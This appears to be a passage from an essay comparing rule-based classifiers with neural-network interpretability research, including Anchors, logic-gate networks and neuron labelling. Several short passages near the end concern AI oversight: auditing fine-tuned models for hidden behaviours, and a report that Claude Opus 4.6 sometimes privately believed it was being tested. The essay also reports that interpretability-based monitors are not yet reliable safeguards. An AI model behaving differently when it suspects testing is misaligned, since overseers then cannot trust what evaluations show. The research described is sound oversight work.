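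According to *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014), Con Edison used the predictions to help choose which manholes to inspect and where to fit vented covers, which let gas escape before it can explode. The company planned to spend $52.8 million on the covers between 2013 and 2017. The researchers also found evidence that inspections had made the most vulnerable manholes substantially safer. This benefit comes from inspecting the right manholes, which an equally accurate black box could also have picked.

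### Which projects get written up

Not all reports from industry describe methods in use. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026), written at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, proposes a way to advise people whom a model has turned down. The usual advice is the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but a change that only just reverses it may fail if the data are slightly off. The proposed method instead looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen level of confidence, such as 80%, and uses a probabilistic Tsetlin machine to show which clauses account for the difference.

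The experiment tested the method on two artificial datasets and two small standard ones. One of the standard datasets covers 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer. Its three features are the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of lymph nodes with cancer. A patient could not act on advice to change any of these. The experiment shows that the search works, but nobody used the results to make a decision.

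The people who build a model usually write the report on its use. Caruana now develops additive models and Rudin develops simple ones, and each describes a case in which a black box was the mistake. Their accounts may be true, but both are recollections of events many years earlier, and the black boxes' developers haven't given their side.

Published cases are also unusual. Suppose ten hospitals each train a rule learner, and all ten models contain a dangerous rule. A doctor at one hospital notices the rule, and the team publishes a paper about it. Nobody notices at the other nine, so they publish nothing. The published record would then show readers catching the error every time, when they caught it one time in ten. Similarly, a project where a black box worked without trouble offers no lesson about interpretability and may never appear in this literature.

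The ankle rules are less open to this problem because many independent groups have studied them and published unflattering results as well. Stiell, who developed the rules, was one of the researchers who found that most doctors couldn't identify all five components. But the ankle rules are famous because they worked, and rules that failed validation or that no hospital adopted would give a less favourable picture.

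The Bronx test also avoided selection, because the team made its ranking before it had any data from 2009. A hospital could test readers in a similar way by planting known errors in its data, training both a rule set and a neural network, and counting how many errors doctors find in each. None of the projects described here did this.

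## How far neural networks can be read

Doctors who searched a neural network for planted errors would need something to read. A separate program could write rules that describe the network's behaviour, or the hospital could use a network built entirely from logic. Researchers have also tried to work out what the parts of ordinary networks do, and in October 2026 one researcher announced that most parts are much easier to understand than the field had believed.

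### Fitting a rule to a network's behaviour

Anchors, the post hoc method that Siala and colleagues tested, explains one prediction at a time with an IF–THEN rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published it in 2018. It works with any model because it uses only the model's predictions. The program starts with an empty rule and adds a condition that is true of the input. It then generates many altered inputs that still satisfy the rule and measures how often the prediction stays the same, which is the rule's *precision*. It keeps adding conditions until the precision has, with high confidence, reached a threshold, typically 95%.

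The one-unit lender from the first section is a network small enough to try this on. It denies anyone with a past default, and anyone with high debt and no job. One applicant it rejects has no past default, no job and high debt. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the network denies 75% of people with high debt and 75% of people without a job, so neither condition is enough by itself. Together they have a precision of 100%, so "IF NOT employed AND high debt THEN deny" is a correct explanation.

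Now suppose that only 4% of applicants with high debt have both a job and no past default. "High debt" alone then has a precision of 96%, so the program can stop there and report "IF high debt THEN deny". This changes the explanation of the same network. An approved applicant might receive the rule "IF employed AND NOT past default THEN approve", which is always right. Someone with high debt, a job and no past default satisfies both rules, a case of negative overlap.

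Siala and colleagues found many such conflicts when they repeated the experiments from the original Anchors paper. For a neural network that predicted incomes from census data, Anchors produced 597 different rules, and 3,212 pairs of them contradicted each other. These were a small share of the pairs with opposite predictions, but someone who receives one rule can't tell whether it contradicts another. For the networks that predicted reoffending and bad loans, Anchors produced 150 and 66 conflicting pairs.

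Logistic regression had the largest share of conflicts on all three datasets, even though it is the simplest of the four models. Siala and colleagues suggest that Anchors gives better explanations for models that predict better. The loan data don't fit that pattern well, since logistic regression had the second-highest test accuracy on them.

A conflict is consistent with the method's guarantee, because a precision of 95% allows for exceptions. But the rule is printed in the same form as a rule from a decision set, so a rejected applicant who reads "IF high debt THEN deny" has no reason to suspect that it was only found to hold for most of the inputs the program tried.

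### Is the explanation true of the network?

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model does. An Anchors rule's precision is one measure of faithfulness, but it depends on which inputs the program samples, as the loan example shows. A solver can instead check a rule against every possible input. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* applied this check to Anchors rules for boosted trees, and some failed badly. The check becomes very slow for large networks.

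Researchers often test explanations that only list the most important inputs by removing those inputs and checking whether the prediction changes. But a photograph with the listed pixels blacked out looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the picture is strange rather than because those pixels mattered.

Another check is to run the explanation method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several popular interpretation methods produce plausible explanations for such networks. They compare this result to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions,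 because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

A map of the pixels that affect a random network's output could be perfectly accurate. But if a method gives sensible-looking explanations even for a network that has learned nothing, looking sensible is no evidence that an explanation is right. Similarly, an untrained Tsetlin machine with random clauses would print rules as neatly as a trained one, and those rules would describe the machine exactly even though it would be useless.

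### Networks that consist of logic

Post hoc explanation would be unnecessary if the network were already a logical formula, and some networks are. In a binarised network, each unit counts how many of its inputs match a stored pattern and switches on if the count is high enough. A unit with three inputs that needs two matches with the pattern "a, NOT b, c" is the DNF formula

> (a AND NOT b) OR (a AND c) OR (NOT b AND c).

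The translation is exact, but the formula grows quickly. A unit with nine inputs that requires five matches takes 126 clauses. A unit with all 784 pixels of a digit image as inputs that requires half of them to match takes more than 10²³⁴ clauses.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this explosion by naming intermediate results, such as "at least three of the first five inputs match". This keeps the formula short enough for a SAT solver to prove, for example, that no small change to an image alters the prediction. But a person would have to keep track of thousands of these results, and in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, adding one intermediate concept slowed readers by about six seconds.

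In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2022) trained networks made only of logic gates. Each gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, from sources picked at random before training. The two inputs have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and XOR. Training determines which of the 16 goes in each position in the network.

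A choice among 16 gates can't change gradually, so during training each position computes a weighted average of all 16, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Signals take values between 0 and 1 during this stage. For inputs a and b, AND becomes a × b and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. After training, each position keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which leaves pure propositional logic. Each class has its own group of gates in the last layer, and the network predicts the class whose group contains the most 1s.

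A later version by Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), slides small trees of gates across the image:

| Task | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 48,000 | 97.7% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 384,000 | 98.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5.1 million | 62.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional | 61 million | 86.3% |

The last result is well above the 75.1% that Sharma and colleagues reached on the same photographs with 60,000 Tsetlin machine clauses. Both kinds of model apply propositional logic and then count votes.

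Nobody could read the gate networks, though. The smallest one in the table has six layers of 8,000 gates, with 800 gates voting for each digit. One vote can depend on 64 pixels through 63 gates. Checking one gate per second would take over 13 hours for this network and almost two years for the one with 61 million gates. Petersen and colleagues designed them for speed, and the networks are extremely fast.

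A model can be written entirely in AND, OR and NOT and still be as opaque as any other neural network. A Tsetlin machine has one advantage over a gate network. Its ordinary clauses are flat, so a reader can understand when one is true without looking at any other, whereas the meaning of a gate in the sixth layer depends on all the gates beneath it that feed into it.

### Neurons, concepts and circuits

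Most neural networks contain no logic gates, so anyone who wants to read them has to find out what their units do. Interpretability researchers usually call the units *neurons*. They look for inputs that make a neuron *fire*, meaning that its output is far from zero, and then try to name what those inputs have in common. They also look for *circuits*, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a task together. (They call the concepts a network represents "features", but these aren't the input columns that the word means in rule learning.)

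Early attempts found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If that is right, a neuron's label means little. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activity of many neurons as a short list of separate concepts. This gives the reader a second model to understand, and it may not represent the first accurately.

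### "Already clean"

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped discover the examples that made superposition popular. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both have.

Part of his evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first found such neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After he made ordinary improvements to the network's design, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks used broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for all cars, where a larger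 network had several for different kinds of car.

For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls them its *poles*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. When a neuron seems to have unrelated functions, he often finds that one developed from another during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

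The 90% is a rough estimate, as Cammarata points out. It depends on how weak an output still counts and on what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, which could be one concept or three. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis and would have left the number out if early reviewers hadn't wanted one. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools explain some of the difference, and looser standards might too.

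Other researchers soon objected, as Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks the claim stretches the meaning of "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Newsroom America also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the work little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers so far understand under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

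Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone could know the job titles of 90% of a company's employees and have almost no idea how the company makes decisions. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### What a label can predict

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic tests of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents ran experiments on the model's neurons and wrote a short description of each one they examined. Another language model then used only the description to predict what the neuron would do.

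The judge could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because most random passages have nothing to do with the *Titanic* or whatever else the neuron detects. The hard cases are passages that resemble what the neuron detects but don't make it fire. Even a description that is 95% accurate can produce mostly false positives if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the description is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about one flagged passage in six would make the neuron fire.

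A more demanding test switched a neuron off and replaced its output with values that the judge guessed from the description. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and for strong outputs the guessed values undid 73% of the damage that could have been undone. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about individual neurons, though Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

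Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached similar conclusions in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, fires when a text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about the Gospel writer John. In both cases, it adds the name "John" to the output. An automated description based on what makes the neuron fire doesn't mention John.

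In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron could still add different concepts in different texts, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons add only one concept. The researchers also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Facts are spread across neurons, so making the model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

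Labelled neurons are already somewhat useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers picked neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. This audit is close to the test a hospital would need, though the auditor was looking for odd behaviour in a language model rather than errors in patient records.

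### Why a full account is hard

Even with a correct label for every neuron, a reader would have to follow many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of a model's neuron outputs at each step raised its *loss*, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. That still left 320 neurons per layer for every token, not counting a group they left untouched. In a network with 40 such layers, a reader would have to follow 12,800 neurons to explain the prediction of one token.

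*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, reports the same test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons a model needs per token rises about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, even though the share it needs falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. A person would therefore have to follow more neurons in the larger models, although the lower percentage makes them look tidier.

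The connections between a network's parts can also be hard to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that the hope of reading a network's weights like a computer program can fail even if every concept has a correct label, because the concepts have to share a limited number of channels between layers.

Suppose a network has to pass on three concepts using only two numbers. It can represent each concept as an arrow in a plane, with 120° between any two. A later unit that measures along the first arrow gets 1 when only the first concept is present and −0.5 when only the second is, because the second arrow points partly the other way. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the second concept counts as evidence against the first, but the −0.5 is only a side effect of fitting three concepts into two numbers. Turner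 and colleagues call such connections *interference weights*. Some link concepts that never occur together in real text, so they look important but have no effect.

One way to avoid this is to train networks with far fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. One of their circuits closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a later part finds the opening mark and copies its type. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar loss.

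A neuron with few connections is a lot like a clause with few literals. People can follow the circuits in these sparse models, which contain no AND or OR, but not those in the gate networks, which are pure logic. However, sparse models need much more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, and the OpenAI researchers found it hard to keep larger ones interpretable.

For ordinary models, two of the leading teams have lowered their ambitions. Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable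 components, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team also changed its priorities because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic needs tools now to investigate misbehaviour.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, gives a more basic reason for pessimism. Researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, which may be impossible. The same argument applies to a Tsetlin machine with 20,000 clauses. Published successes can hide the problem, because researchers tend to show the circuits they managed to work out. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers acknowledged on their Transformer Circuits Thread that the cases they highlighted were a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools.

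Anthropic now puts more hope in translating a network's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together, one to turn internal activity into text and the other to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. If the reconstruction is good, the text must contain much of the relevant information.

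During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method showed that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. But the training directly rewards explanations only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, but that they aren't reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Like Anchors, these tools give post hoc explanations that need to be checked independently.

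### A labelled neuron and a clause

Cammarata's 90% and the 100% of clauses that anyone can print measure different things. A neuron's weights also define an exact condition, which anyone who has the weights can print. Nobody would read that condition, because it may contain thousands of numbers, so researchers replace it with a label.

Some clauses don't need a label. A loan officer can understand "NOT employed AND high debt" as written, and it is the exact condition. A clause with forty pixel literals does need a label, but calling it "a vertical stroke near the middle" is the same kind of approximation as labeling a neuron "*Titanic*", and the description would have to be tested in the same way. Developers of Tsetlin machines have mostly judged such descriptions by eye.

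| | Labelled neuron | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader has | an approximate description | an exact condition, perhaps a long one |
| Replacing the part with its description | recovers about 73% of the damage, for strong outputs | loses nothing |
| Effect on the prediction | passes through all later layers | a known number of votes |
| Parts active in one prediction | thousands in a large language model | at least 80 for a confident prediction by the film-review machine |

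The clause does better in every row, but the models are hardly comparable. Large language models write code and answer questions, which no rule-based classifier can do. A small network trained on a lender's data would have far fewer neurons to label.

In both Tsetlin machines and neural networks, it is hard to judge how much a single part matters. If a Tsetlin machine reaches a decision by 80 votes, deleting any one clause with a single vote leaves a margin of at least 79, so the prediction stays the same. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that changing one neuron in a language model usually isn't enough to change a fact it has learned. So a reader who fully understands one clause may still not know why a review was rated as negative.

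The exactness of clauses is most useful for showing that a classifier doesn't use something. Berge and colleagues found "Stiansand", a fragment of a city's name, in their allergy clauses. If it were in no clause, the machine couldn't use it, and a program could confirm this quickly however many clauses there were. Neuron labels can't prove that a network ignores something, because they are approximate and may leave out weak effects. A lender with tabular data can get the same guarantee for a neural network by removing the relevant column before training. Neither guarantee covers substitutes, such as a postcode that reveals an applicant's race.
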